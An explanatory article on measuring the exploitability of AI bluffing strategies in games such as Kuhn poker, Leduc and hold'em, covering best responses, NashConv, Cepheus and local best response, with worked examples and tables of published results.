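# Exploitability and best-response evaluation of AI bluffing strategies

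## What is a bluffing strategy, and what is its exploitability?

In games such as poker and Liar's Dice, each player hides something that helps decide who wins, such as cards, dice or a row of digits. A player with a weak hand bluffs by making a bet or claim that would pass for a strong one. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long used these games as test beds, and they judge a bluffing program in two ways. They can measure how much it wins from particular opponents, or how much it would lose to the opponent best equipped to beat it, one who knows exactly how often it bluffs and with which hands. Game theorists define exploitability as how far that worst-case result falls short of the best result any player could guarantee.

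### Hidden information and mixed policies

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised Kuhn poker in 1950 as a small model of poker. The deck has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and receive one card, and neither sees the third. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. If the first player checks, the second either checks too or bets one chip, in which case the first must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The loser is down one chip if both players checked or one folded, and two chips if a bet was called.

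A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Those two situations belong to one information set, the set of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. (In chess every information set has a single member, because both players see the whole board.) Johanson (2013) notes in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* that a strategy has to depend on the information set and not on the true state of the game, since no player can act on unknown cards. A strategy, or policy, therefore lists the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets, two for each card, so six probabilities describe a player's whole strategy.

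Some policies always take the same action at a given decision point. Others mix, choosing at random among several actions, which is often necessary in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows you always play rock can beat you every time, but knowing that you choose each move with equal probability gives them no advantage.

Bluffing works the same way. If the first player has a jack, they lose every showdown, so a bet can win only if the second player folds. Whether the second player should fold a queen depends on which other hands the first player bets. Suppose the first player bets every king and checks everything else. A bet then always means a king, so the second player should fold a queen, and the first player's kings earn little. If the first player instead bets every king and every jack, a bet is equally likely to come from either card. Calling with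 a queen then breaks even on average, while folding loses the ante, so the second player should always call with a queen. They would also call with a king, so each bluff with a jack loses two chips, whereas checking and then folding would have lost one. In equilibrium, the first player bluffs at a frequency between never and always that makes calling and folding equally good for a second player with a queen.

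A player's range is the probability distribution over the hidden hands that player may hold, given the player's actions so far. In this example, the first player's range consists of the probabilities that the second player assigns to king and jack. The range behind the same bet was all kings in one case and half kings, half jacks in the other. A bluffing strategy is therefore a set of frequencies over all hands, not a single act. One bet with a jack is one sample of the strategy, so an observer learns hardly anything from it about whether the player bluffs too much or too little. To judge that, one has to know how often the player bets with jacks, queens and kings, and also how often the player calls, since the opponent bluffs too.

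### The games, from twelve information sets upwards

Leduc hold'em adds a second betting round and a public card. Southey and colleagues designed it for *Bayes' Bluff* (2012; first published in 2005) to keep the strategic elements of full poker in a game of manageable size. The deck has six cards, in two suits and three ranks. Each player antes one chip and receives one private card. A bet is two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most one raise per round. A private card that pairs the public card beats any that does not. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) notes that the extra round allows new kinds of deception, including the semi-bluff, a bet on a weak hand that may still improve.

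In Liar's Dice, players roll their dice in secret and take turns bidding on how many dice, across all players, show a certain face. Each bid must be higher than the last, until someone challenges and the players reveal their dice. Liar's Poker uses digits instead of dice. A round can end only after all the other players have challenged a bid, and the bidder may then raise it once more instead of standing by it. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) labels versions of the game by hand size and number of digits, so "3x3" means each player holds three digits drawn from 1, 2 and 3.

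Texas hold'em is the poker played in casinos and televised tournaments. Each player gets two private cards from a full deck, five public cards are dealt in three steps, and there are four betting rounds. "Heads-up" means with two players. The rules set the size of every bet in the limit game, while no-limit players may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to all they have left.

The counts below come from *NashPG* (2025) for Kuhn poker, Leduc and Liar's Dice, from Dewey and colleagues for Liar's Poker, and from Johanson for hold'em.

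| Game | Hidden from the opponent | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | one card of three | 12 information sets |
| Leduc hold'em | one card of six | 936 information sets |
| Liar's Poker, 3x3, three players | three digits | 10¹⁷ states |
| Liar's Dice, five dice each | five dice | at least 2.9 × 10²⁰ information sets |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | two cards | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em, stacks of 200 big blinds | two cards | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets |

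Merging hands that differ only in which suit is which reduces the last figure to 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰, which is too small a reduction to help much. Researchers usually shrink the no-limit game by allowing only a few bet sizes. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, reduce it to 4.42 × 10¹³ information sets by allowing a player only to fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. A statement about a program's exploitability "in no-limit hold'em" is therefore hard to interpret without the list of permitted bets. Timbers and colleagues call an exact calculation of exploitability barely feasible for the limit game and intractable for the full no-limit game.

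### Best response, game value and exploitability

The first player's payoff, u₁(π₁, π₂), is the average number of chips they win per hand when they use policy π₁ and the second player uses π₂. These are two-player zero-sum games, so one player's winnings are the other's losses and u₂ = −u₁.

A best response is the policy that wins the most, on average, against one given fixed policy. Call the amount it wins W:

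W₂(π₁) = max over π₂ of u₂(π₁, π₂)

W₁(π₂) = max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

The best-responding player knows every probability in the opponent's policy but not the opponent's cards. A player who could also see the cards would win more, but those winnings would not measure how well the policy bluffs.

An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. With two players, each policy is then a best response to the other. In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the first player the same average result, the game value v₁, and this is also the most that the first player can guarantee against any opponent whatever:

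v₁ = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

The second player's value is v₂ = −v₁. In Kuhn poker v₁ is −1/18, because acting first is a disadvantage. A flawless first player still loses a chip every eighteen hands, on average, to a flawless second player, so it would be unfair to measure a policy's weakness from zero. Exploitability measures it from the game value instead. It is how far the policy's average result against its best response falls below that value:

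E₁(π₁) = v₁ − (−W₂(π₁)) = v₁ + W₂(π₁)

E₂(π₂) = v₂ + W₁(π₂)

NashConv is the sum of both players' exploitabilities. Since v₁ + v₂ = 0, the game value drops out:

NashConv = E₁ + E₂ = W₂(π₁) + W₁(π₂)

Because the game value cancels out, a program can be graded without finding it, which Timbers and colleagues point out is in general as hard as finding an optimal policy. Grading requires only two best responses, one for each seat. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a software library that much of this research uses, defines NashConv slightly differently, as the total that the players would gain if each switched to a best response while the other kept its strategy. In a zero-sum game the two definitions give the same number.

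We can check the algebra using a Kuhn poker player who tosses a fair coin at every decision. Against the best possible opponent, this player loses an average of 1/2 chip per hand in the second seat and 5/12 in the first. Measured from the game value, the exploitabilities are 1/18 + 1/2 = 5/9 in the second seat and −1/18 + 5/12 = 13/36 in the first. The two exploitabilities add up to 11/12, as do the two losses.

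A policy with zero exploitability averages at least the game value against any opponent, however well informed. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Such a policy can still win little against weak opponents. Random play in rock-paper-scissors has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even on average against somebody who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

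### A factor of two, and the units

Published figures for the same policy can differ by a factor of two, depending on whether the source divides NashConv by the number of players. For uniformly random play in Leduc, Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.74, while Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, report an exploitability of 2.3736. Reddi and colleagues, like OpenSpiel, average over the two seats; their figure for random play in Kuhn poker, 0.4583, is half of the 11/12 above. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, also halve NashConv, but *Easy as ABCs* (2024) calls the undivided sum "exploitability". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which set out to reproduce earlier results, had to convert them to one convention before comparing them. To compare figures safely, readers need to look up the formula behind each one or, failing that,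 check what value the same source gives for random play.

The units are also easy to confuse. Full-size poker uses blinds instead of antes. Before the deal, one player must put in the small blind and another the big blind, which is usually twice as much. Poker players count winnings in big blinds per 100 hands, or bb/100. Researchers more often use thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/h and sometimes mb/h. One bb/100 equals 10 mbb/h. A program that loses 50 mbb/h is losing 5 bb/100, or $5 a hand in a game with a $100 big blind.

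A player who folds every hand of heads-up hold'em is a useful reference point. That player loses the big blind in one seat and the small blind in the other, so NashConv is 1.5 big blinds, the value that Timbers and colleagues list. The average over the two seats is 0.75 big blinds per hand, or 750 mbb/h. A program more exploitable than this would lose less to its worst-case opponent by folding every hand. Leduc has no blinds, and *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) counts the one-chip ante as the big blind, which puts the exploitability of random play at roughly 2,370 mbb/h.

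Exploitability measures how much a policy can lose to a worst-case opponent, which researchers either calculate exactly or approximate. Matches against fixed opponents, such as other programs or language models, measure only how well the policy does against those opponents. Matches against people measure how well it does against players who can study it and adapt during play. Dewey and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on one agent, Solly, in two-player 3x3 Liar's Poker. Solly won 60% of hands against the language model GPT-4.1, 48% against elite human players (over only 100 hands) and 44% against an opponent the researchers had trained specifically to beat it.

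## How is the worst-case loss calculated exactly?

In Kuhn poker, finding a best response takes about a page of arithmetic. Suppose the first player always bets a king, never bets a queen, and bets a jack as a bluff with probability b. If the first player checks and the second bets, the first folds a jack and calls with a queen two-thirds of the time. Only b varies, so we calculate how much the best possible second player wins at each value of b.

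### The cost of bluffing too little or too much

At five of the second player's six information sets, the best action does not depend on b. With a king, the second player should call any bet, and should bet after a check because the first player sometimes calls with a queen. With a jack, the second player should fold to a bet, because the first player must have a king. If the first player checks instead, the first player must have a queen, since they would have bet a king. Bluffing with the jack then wins one chip a third of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as checking. With a queen after a check, the second player must be facing a jack, and wins one chip whether they bet or check.

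That leaves the case where the second player holds the queen, faces a bet, and has to decide whether the first player is bluffing. The table gives the second player's average winnings, in chips, on each of the six equally likely deals.

| First player's card | Second player's card | If queens fold to a bet | If queens call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | 1 − 2b | 1 + b |
| Jack | King | 1 + b | 1 + b |
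| Queen | Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | King | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| King | Jack | −1 | −1 |
| King | Queen | −1 | −2 |
| **Total** | | 2/3 − b | 2b − 1/3 |

In the top row, for example, the first player bets the jack with probability b. The second player, who holds the queen, then loses one chip by folding or wins two by calling. The rest of the time, the first player checks and loses one chip.

Calling gives the higher total when 2b − 1/3 is greater than 2/3 − b, which happens when b > 1/3. The first player's range gives the same threshold. If the second player holds a queen, the first player's bet represents a king with weight 1 or a jack with weight b, so when b = 1/3, one bet in four is a bluff. Calling then wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding.

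The best responder takes the larger total, and dividing by the six deals gives the average per hand:

W₂(b) = (1/6) max(2/3 − b, 2b − 1/3)

Adding the first player's game value, −1/18, gives the exploitability:

E₁(b) = (1/6) max(1/3 − b, 2b − 2/3)

| Bluffing frequency b | Best reply with a queen | Exploitability, chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fold | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| 1/6 | fold | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |
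| 1/3 | either | 0 |
| 1/2 | call | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| 2/3 | call | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| 1 | call | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 |

Equilibrium play here includes betting a jack with probability b = 1/3, so a player with any other value of b makes a frequency mistake, using the right action with the wrong probability. Bluffing half the time has the same worst-case loss as never bluffing, although 1/2 is only half as far from 1/3 as zero is. Bluffing every time has four times that loss.

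The best responder changes their reply at b = 1/3. Below that point they fold queens. An extra bluff then gains two chips against a queen, because the first player wins the ante instead of losing it, and loses one more chip against a king. A player who bluffs too rarely misses this net gain of one chip over the two deals. Above 1/3 the best responder calls with queens, so an extra bluff loses one more chip against either card, or two in all. Each step above 1/3 therefore adds twice as much to the worst-case loss as an equal step below it, and b can move twice as far above 1/3 as below.

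This curve depends on two conditions. The opponent has to switch replies as b changes, since a second player who always called with a third of their queens would win 1/18 of a chip per hand at every value of b. The rest of the first player's policy also has to stay fixed. Kuhn poker has equilibria without any opening bluffs, but in those the first player does not bet every king.

### The same calculation for any game tree

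Computers find a best response by the same steps, organised as one walk through the game tree. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard version. On the way down, the program tracks a reach probability for each hidden hand, which is the probability that chance deals the hand and that the player under evaluation then takes the actions seen so far. The program leaves out the best responder's own probabilities because it is still trying to find them.

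When the hand ends, the program multiplies each possible payoff by its reach probability and adds up the results over all hidden hands in the information set. It then works back towards the start. Where the opponent or chance acts, it adds up the values of the branches. Where the best responder acts, it keeps the action with the highest value. If I is one of the best responder's information sets, r(h) is the reach probability of a game situation h in I, and u(h, a) is the average result of taking action a there and playing on as well as possible, then

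V(I) = max over a of [ sum over h in I of r(h) · u(h, a) ]

Working backwards from the end of the game matters when a player acts more than once, because the value of an early bet depends on how well that player plays afterwards. One pass is enough because the policy being evaluated never changes.

The next table shows the full calculation for a first player who bluffs half their jacks. Each deal has probability 1/6, so in each deal where the first player holds a jack, betting and checking each have a reach probability of 1/12.

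| Second player's information set | Possible cards and reach probabilities | Fold or check | Call or bet | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, facing a bet | king 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| Jack, after a check | queen 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen, facing a bet | jack 1/12, king 1/6 | −1/4 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen, after a check | jack 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| King, facing a bet | jack 1/12 | −1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
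| King, after a check | jack 1/12, queen 1/6 | 1/4 | 13/36 | 13/36 |

The values kept add up to 1/9. Subtracting the 1/18 that the second player could win against a flawless opponent leaves 1/18, which matches the formula. Grading a program that plays both seats requires repeating the walk from the other side.

### What goes wrong if the best responder sees the cards

When evaluating the formula, the program must sum over the hidden hands before choosing an action. If it instead chooses the best action separately for each hidden hand and then sums, it in effect lets the best responder see the opponent's card.

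Under the equilibrium policy, b = 1/3, a best responder who cannot see the bettor's card does equally well by calling or folding with a queen against a bet, and wins 1/18 of a chip per hand overall. A best responder who can see the card calls when the bet comes from a jack and folds when it comes from a king. The six deals then bring 4/3, 4/3, −1, 5/3, −1 and −1 chips, in the order of the first table, for an average of 2/9 of a chip per hand. The faulty program would report an exploitability of 2/9 − 1/18 = 1/6 for a policy that nobody can exploit. It would also fail to model why the bluff works, which is that the opponent must respond to a bet the same way whether the bettor holds a jack or a king.

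A similar mistake can occur in games with simultaneous moves, because programs usually represent them as one player moving after the other. *NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a learning method that builds its own model of a game, therefore keeps the first mover's action out of the second mover's information set when calculating best responses. A known equilibrium is a good test of such code, since a calculated exploitability clearly above zero points to an error.

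### Limit hold'em in a day

The standard walk visits every game state once. Johanson and colleagues count 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states in heads-up limit hold'em, so a computer that handled three billion of them per second would need ten years. Until 2011, researchers therefore compared hold'em programs mainly through tournaments. Johanson and colleagues cut the calculation to about a day with four changes that keep the answer exact.

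The most important change was to walk through public states, each of which consists of what an onlooker who sees no private cards would know. In Kuhn poker, "the first player has bet" is one public state. The first player reaches it with weight b for a jack, 0 for a queen and 1 for a king, whatever the second player holds. The program can work out this list once and use it for all three of the second player's cards, leaving out the card that player holds. In hold'em, up to 1,326 private hands share each public state, so one set of queries to the opponent's strategy replaces 1,326. The program passes a list of reach probabilities down the tree and brings back a list of values, one for each of the best responder's hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this may have made the calculation 110 times faster.

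They also found a quicker way to score showdowns. Once all five public cards are out, each player can hold 1,081 different hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million comparisons. Because only the ranking of the hands matters, the program can instead sort them from weakest to strongest and move up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent holds a weaker, equal or stronger hand. Two players cannot hold the same card, so the program subtracts the opponent's hands that contain either of the best responder's cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. This gives the same result as comparing every pair, in about an eighth of the time.

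The third change merges situations that differ only in their suits. In Leduc, where suits never matter, this reduces the 936 information sets to 288. In hold'em, it makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, but the result is correct only if the program under evaluation also treats the merged hands alike. Finally, Johanson and colleagues split the tree where the first public cards appear. Each of the 24,570 pieces took about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 days of processor time, which 72 processors finished in just over a day.

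The first players tested had obvious faults. In the worst case, a player that folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, the reference point given earlier. One that always calls loses 1,163 mbb/h, and one that always raises loses 3,698. The last figure matched an independent calculation posted on a poker forum in 2007. As in Kuhn poker, betting too much loses far more than betting too little.

Seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mbb/h. By a common rule of thumb, a strong professional aims to win 50 mbb/h, so a perfectly informed opponent could win more than two and a half times that against even the least exploitable program. Match results gave little indication of these weaknesses. Four of the entrants lost between 1 and 9 mbb/h to Rockhopper, the competition's top-ranked program, yet their exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h.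 Rockhopper's own exploitability was 300 mbb/h. PULPO, the program at 399, was designed to do better against weak opponents, even though this increased its worst-case loss, and it won the event that rewarded total winnings. Johanson and colleagues add that an opponent who did not know a program's whole strategy in advance would be unlikely to win the full amount.

### Near equilibrium in a simplified game, exploitable in the real one

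Most of these programs came from attempts to compute an equilibrium, and their designers had often come very close to the equilibrium of a simplified game, called an abstraction. Full limit hold'em was too large, so designers sorted similar hands into groups and made the program play every hand in a group the same way. The calculation then found a strategy that was safe against opponents who also could not tell those hands apart, but real opponents can.

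A deliberately crude version of Kuhn poker shows how much this can matter. Suppose the players see both jacks and queens only as "low cards", although the true cards still decide the showdown. A first player who bets every hand then at least breaks even against any opponent, and no strategy guarantees more. The second player does well with a king, but with a low card loses one chip on average whether they call or fold, because the bet is equally likely to come from a king or the other low card. Betting every hand is therefore an equilibrium strategy, with an exploitability of zero.

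In real Kuhn poker, the second player can treat the two low cards differently. They fold the jack, which loses to either of the other cards, and call with the queen, which beats half the bets. They win 1/3 of a chip per hand, so the exploitability is 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18. The strategy is the same, but this is more than the 2/9 at the top of the bluffing curve because the opponent has more information.

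Earlier research on toy poker games had found cases where grouping hands more finely made a strategy much more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em. With all four ways of grouping hands they tried, exploitability fell as the groups became finer, though with diminishing returns. They also found that as the computation ran on, each new strategy came closer to equilibrium in the simplified game, while its exploitability in the real game dropped quickly at first and then slowly rose. They compare this to overfitting, where a system keeps improving on its training material but gets worse on everything else.

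The researchers also measured some strategies built to be more aggressive. Polaris, a program that played against professionals in 2008, included versions computed for games with altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for the winner of a hand. In theory, these versions bet too often and should be easier to exploit. But one of them was exploitable for 227 mbb/h, slightly less than the 235 mbb/h of the version computed with normal payoffs. The researchers suggest that the extra aggression may have hidden some of the errors that simplifying the game introduced, but they did not test this explanation.

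### Cepheus and what "essentially solved" means

One remedy is to solve the game without simplifying it. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues describe how they computed Cepheus, a strategy for the full limit game. They merged only truly equivalent hands, which left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets.

Their method is a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which two strategies play each other repeatedly. At each information set, the algorithm keeps a score of how much better each action would have done than the strategy's actual play, and it shifts probability towards actions with high scores. Their variant, CFR+, goes through the whole game tree in every round and never lets a score fall below zero, so an action that has long done badly can return as soon as it becomes useful. The computation took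 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. CFR normally outputs the average of the strategies from every round. In this case, the best-response calculation showed that the average was more exploitable than the final strategy, so the researchers discarded the average.

Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h, or 0.000986 big blinds per hand. To count as weakly solved, a game needs a known strategy for each seat that guarantees at least the game value from the opening position. Cepheus falls short of that by a tiny amount, so Bowling and colleagues asked whether anybody could ever notice. They imagined an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so over such a lifetime luck alone can move the average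 by

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

in the wrong direction one time in twenty. An opponent whose true advantage is smaller than this has at least a 1-in-20 chance of ending a lifetime of perfect play behind. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved below 1 mbb/h. The definition depends on how much luck the game contains. In a game with less luck, the same exploitability would show up sooner.

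The calculation also bounds the value of the game. Against a best response, a strategy wins at most the game value of its seat, while the best response wins at least the game value of its own. The results for Cepheus therefore put the dealer's game value between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. The gap between these limits equals NashConv, which is twice Cepheus's exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h.

The researchers used Cepheus as an almost perfect opponent to compare two measures for a series of older programs: how much a best response would win from each one, and how much each one lost in matches against Cepheus. Each match covered a million deals, and the programs played every deal from both sides to reduce the effect of luck.

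| Program | Exploitability, mbb/h | Loss to Cepheus, mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than any earlier program, yet it was by far the most exploitable in the table. Its designers had solved the simplified game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer grouping of hands but gave no guarantee about how the fragments would fit together. Cepheus played a fixed strategy and did not search for the resulting weaknesses, while a best response finds all of them.

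CFR-BR used the same groups of hands as Hyperborean 2011, but it searched for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game instead of the equilibrium of the simplified game. Its exploitability was 37 mbb/h, compared with 106 for Hyperborean. The grouping was therefore responsible for at most about a third of Hyperborean's exploitability, and the rest came from solving for the simplified game's equilibrium. The two programs' results against Cepheus are statistically indistinguishable.

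### Exact results from 2025 and 2026

Newer programs usually learn with neural networks, and for years researchers measured their exploitability exactly only in very small games such as Leduc. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, consider this a poor test. A learner sees each of Leduc's few information sets repeatedly and must get the probabilities there exactly right, whereas in a large game it must play reasonably in situations it has never met.

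They wrote fast exact calculations for five larger games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice each, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The Liar's Dice version has 15.7 million information sets, nearly 17,000 times as many as Leduc. Their software represents each policy as a list of weights, one for every sequence of the player's own actions, which takes roughly a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. As described above, it then combines the opponent's weights with the payoffs to find what each sequence is worth, and picks the best actions by working backwards from the end of the game. For Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, this took 0.45 seconds, compared with 527 seconds for the standard OpenSpiel routine. With five-sided dice, the new software took 11 seconds, while OpenSpiel ran out of memory.

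That speed let Rudolph and colleagues grade 7,000 training runs to find out whether learning to bluff well requires special algorithms. A program that trains against itself with ordinary reinforcement learning may cycle between strategies, bluffing more, then learning to call more, then bluffing less. Many researchers have therefore built methods that borrow from game theory, for instance by training each new policy against the average of all earlier ones. Rudolph and colleagues compared four such methods with three general-purpose "policy gradient" methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that have turned out well. None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones in any of the five games.

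The general methods did need an unusually high weight on the entropy bonus, a reward that learning algorithms often include to keep the choice of action random. Popular software libraries set this weight between 0 and 0.01, but Rudolph and colleagues got the lowest average exploitability with weights between 0.05 and 0.2. This fits what the Kuhn example shows about mixing, and it may explain why the general methods had looked so weak in earlier comparisons.

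The researchers caution that the result may not generalize. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one method from each of three game-theoretic families, which together have dozens of variants. They also stopped every run after 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. In one of the Hex games, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so that player can reach low exploitability without bluffing.

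In 2026, Reddi and colleagues obtained a result that seems to conflict with the finding of Rudolph and colleagues. They trained two general-purpose learners in Kuhn poker and Leduc, including the policy gradient method PPO, which both groups tested. Both learners beat random play, but their exploitability rose and fell during training. Each did better with a second network that imitates the learner's average past behaviour, though in Leduc even these versions stayed short of equilibrium. The two findings can both be true, because Reddi and colleagues used tiny games, and Rudolph and colleagues showed that the size of the entropy bonus alone can change exploitability drastically.

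Exact calculation can also measure how exploitable particular styles of play are. Caen and colleagues started from a near-perfect equilibrium strategy for Leduc and biased it in six directions. They changed the probabilities only at information sets where the equilibrium mixes between actions, so the resulting players mostly err by choosing actions too often or too rarely. They used two strengths of bias and calculated each player's exploitability in big blinds per hand.

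| Style | Weaker bias | Stronger bias |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (rarely raises) | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Over-caller (rarely folds) | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Loose aggressive (plays many hands, raises often) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Tight passive (plays few hands, rarely raises) | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Nit (folds too much) | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Maniac (raises far too much) | 0.46 | 1.26 |

The player who raises too much is again the most exploitable. Under the stronger bias, its exploitability is almost four times that of the passive player. This comparison is rough because the size of the bias may differ between styles, and the players also differ by some random noise.

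All of these calculations require the program's action probabilities at every information set. If the program is a neural network, the evaluator has to query it at each one and record the probabilities in a table. The result is exact for that table. *NashDreamer* follows this procedure and measures the result in the true game rather than in the program's learned model of it. The procedure is impractical for a program that takes long to decide, even if the game itself is manageable. Bowling and colleagues could give no exploitability for PsOpti4, a limit hold'em program from 2003, because it acts too slowly to query at every decision point.

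## What can an opponent that looks one action ahead reveal?

Nobody can calculate a full best response in no-limit hold'em. But if any opponent that plays by the rules wins 100 mbb/h from a program on average, the program must be exploitable for at least that much. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an opponent called local best response (LBR) to find such lower bounds. Like a true best response, LBR uses the program's action probabilities, but it looks only one action ahead. It needs those probabilities only for situations that come up in play, so it also works on programs too slow for a full calculation.

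### How LBR chooses an action

LBR starts each hand with a uniform range for the program, giving the same probability to every pair of cards that does not include one of LBR's own. Each time the program acts, LBR updates the range by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the program would make a certain bet with all of its strong hands but only a tenth of its weak ones, the weak hands shrink to a tenth of their former weight relative to the strong ones. The range is exact because LBR uses the program's real probabilities and does not group similar hands together.

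When it is LBR's turn, it deals out every possible set of remaining public cards to find w, its chance of winning a showdown against that range. It then values a check or call as if nobody will bet again. If the pot is P and a call costs c (zero for a check), then

U(call) = w · P − (1 − w) · c

For a bet or raise of size a, LBR first finds f, the probability that the program folds. It removes the folding hands from the range and works out its chance of winning, w′, against those that remain. The bet is then worth

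U(a) = f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)]

LBR compares these values with zero, the value of folding, and takes the action with the highest value. Folding is worth zero because the chips already in the pot count as neither player's.

Suppose the pot is 10 and LBR has a weak hand that would win 15% of showdowns. Checking is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If LBR bets 10, the program folds 60% of the time, and LBR wins only 10% of the time when the program calls. The bet is worth

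0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 6 − 2.8 = 3.2

LBR therefore bets, and the bet is a bluff because LBR's hand would have beaten only about 18% of the hands that fold (0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15). Betting is worth more than checking because the program folds too often. If the program folded only half the time and LBR still won 10% of the calls, betting and checking would both be worth 1.5.

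The same formula works in Kuhn poker. The first player from the earlier example bets every king and half of their jacks, and LBR sits second with a queen. Before the bet, a jack and a king are equally likely. After it, their weights are 1/2 and 1, so LBR has the better hand a third of the time. The pot is 3 and a call costs 1, so calling is worth 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, and LBR calls. For a general bluffing frequency b, calling is worth (3b − 1)/(1 + b), which is positive only when b is above 1/3, the same threshold as in the exact calculation. The second player in Kuhn poker acts only once, so LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again is correct, and it wins 1/9 of a chip per hand, as much as a best response would.

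### Why its winnings are a lower bound

LBR follows a legal poker strategy without seeing the program's cards, so it cannot win more on average than the best response. This is true however well LBR plays, so an evaluator can restrict its bets, lengthen its look-ahead or change how it values the rest of the hand, and then report whichever version wins the most. Apart from luck in the sample of hands, the result is still a lower bound on what the best response would win.

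A lower bound can be far too low, though, as an example from Kuhn poker shows. Suppose the second player bets every hand after a check, and responds to a bet by folding a jack and calling with a queen or king. LBR, now in the first seat, holds the king. It values a check at 2, the size of the pot, and a bet at 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.5, because the opponent folds half the time and otherwise calls with another chip. So LBR bets, for an average profit of 1.5 chips after subtracting its ante. Checking and then calling the bet that always follows would win two chips every time.

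With a jack or queen, LBR does as well as any strategy could. Overall, it wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, compared with 1/3 for the best response. Adding the second player's game value of 1/18 gives a lower bound of 2/9 on the exploitability, while the true value is 7/18.

### The competition programs of 2016

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline. All four programs grouped similar hands together and had strategies for only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet a different amount, the programs had to translate it into one of those sizes.

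LBR played 50,000 deals against each program, playing each deal from both seats to reduce the effect of luck. The researchers reduced it further by averaging over all the hands the program could have held at each point, instead of counting only the one it did hold.

They also varied LBR's options. In some runs it could only fold or call. In others it could also bet the pot or go all-in, or choose from 56 bets ranging from a twentieth of the pot to all-in. Some versions had to check or call in the first two betting rounds and could choose their actions only in the last two. The table shows how much each program lost to LBR, in mbb/h, with margins of error between 47 and 152.

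| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bets, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

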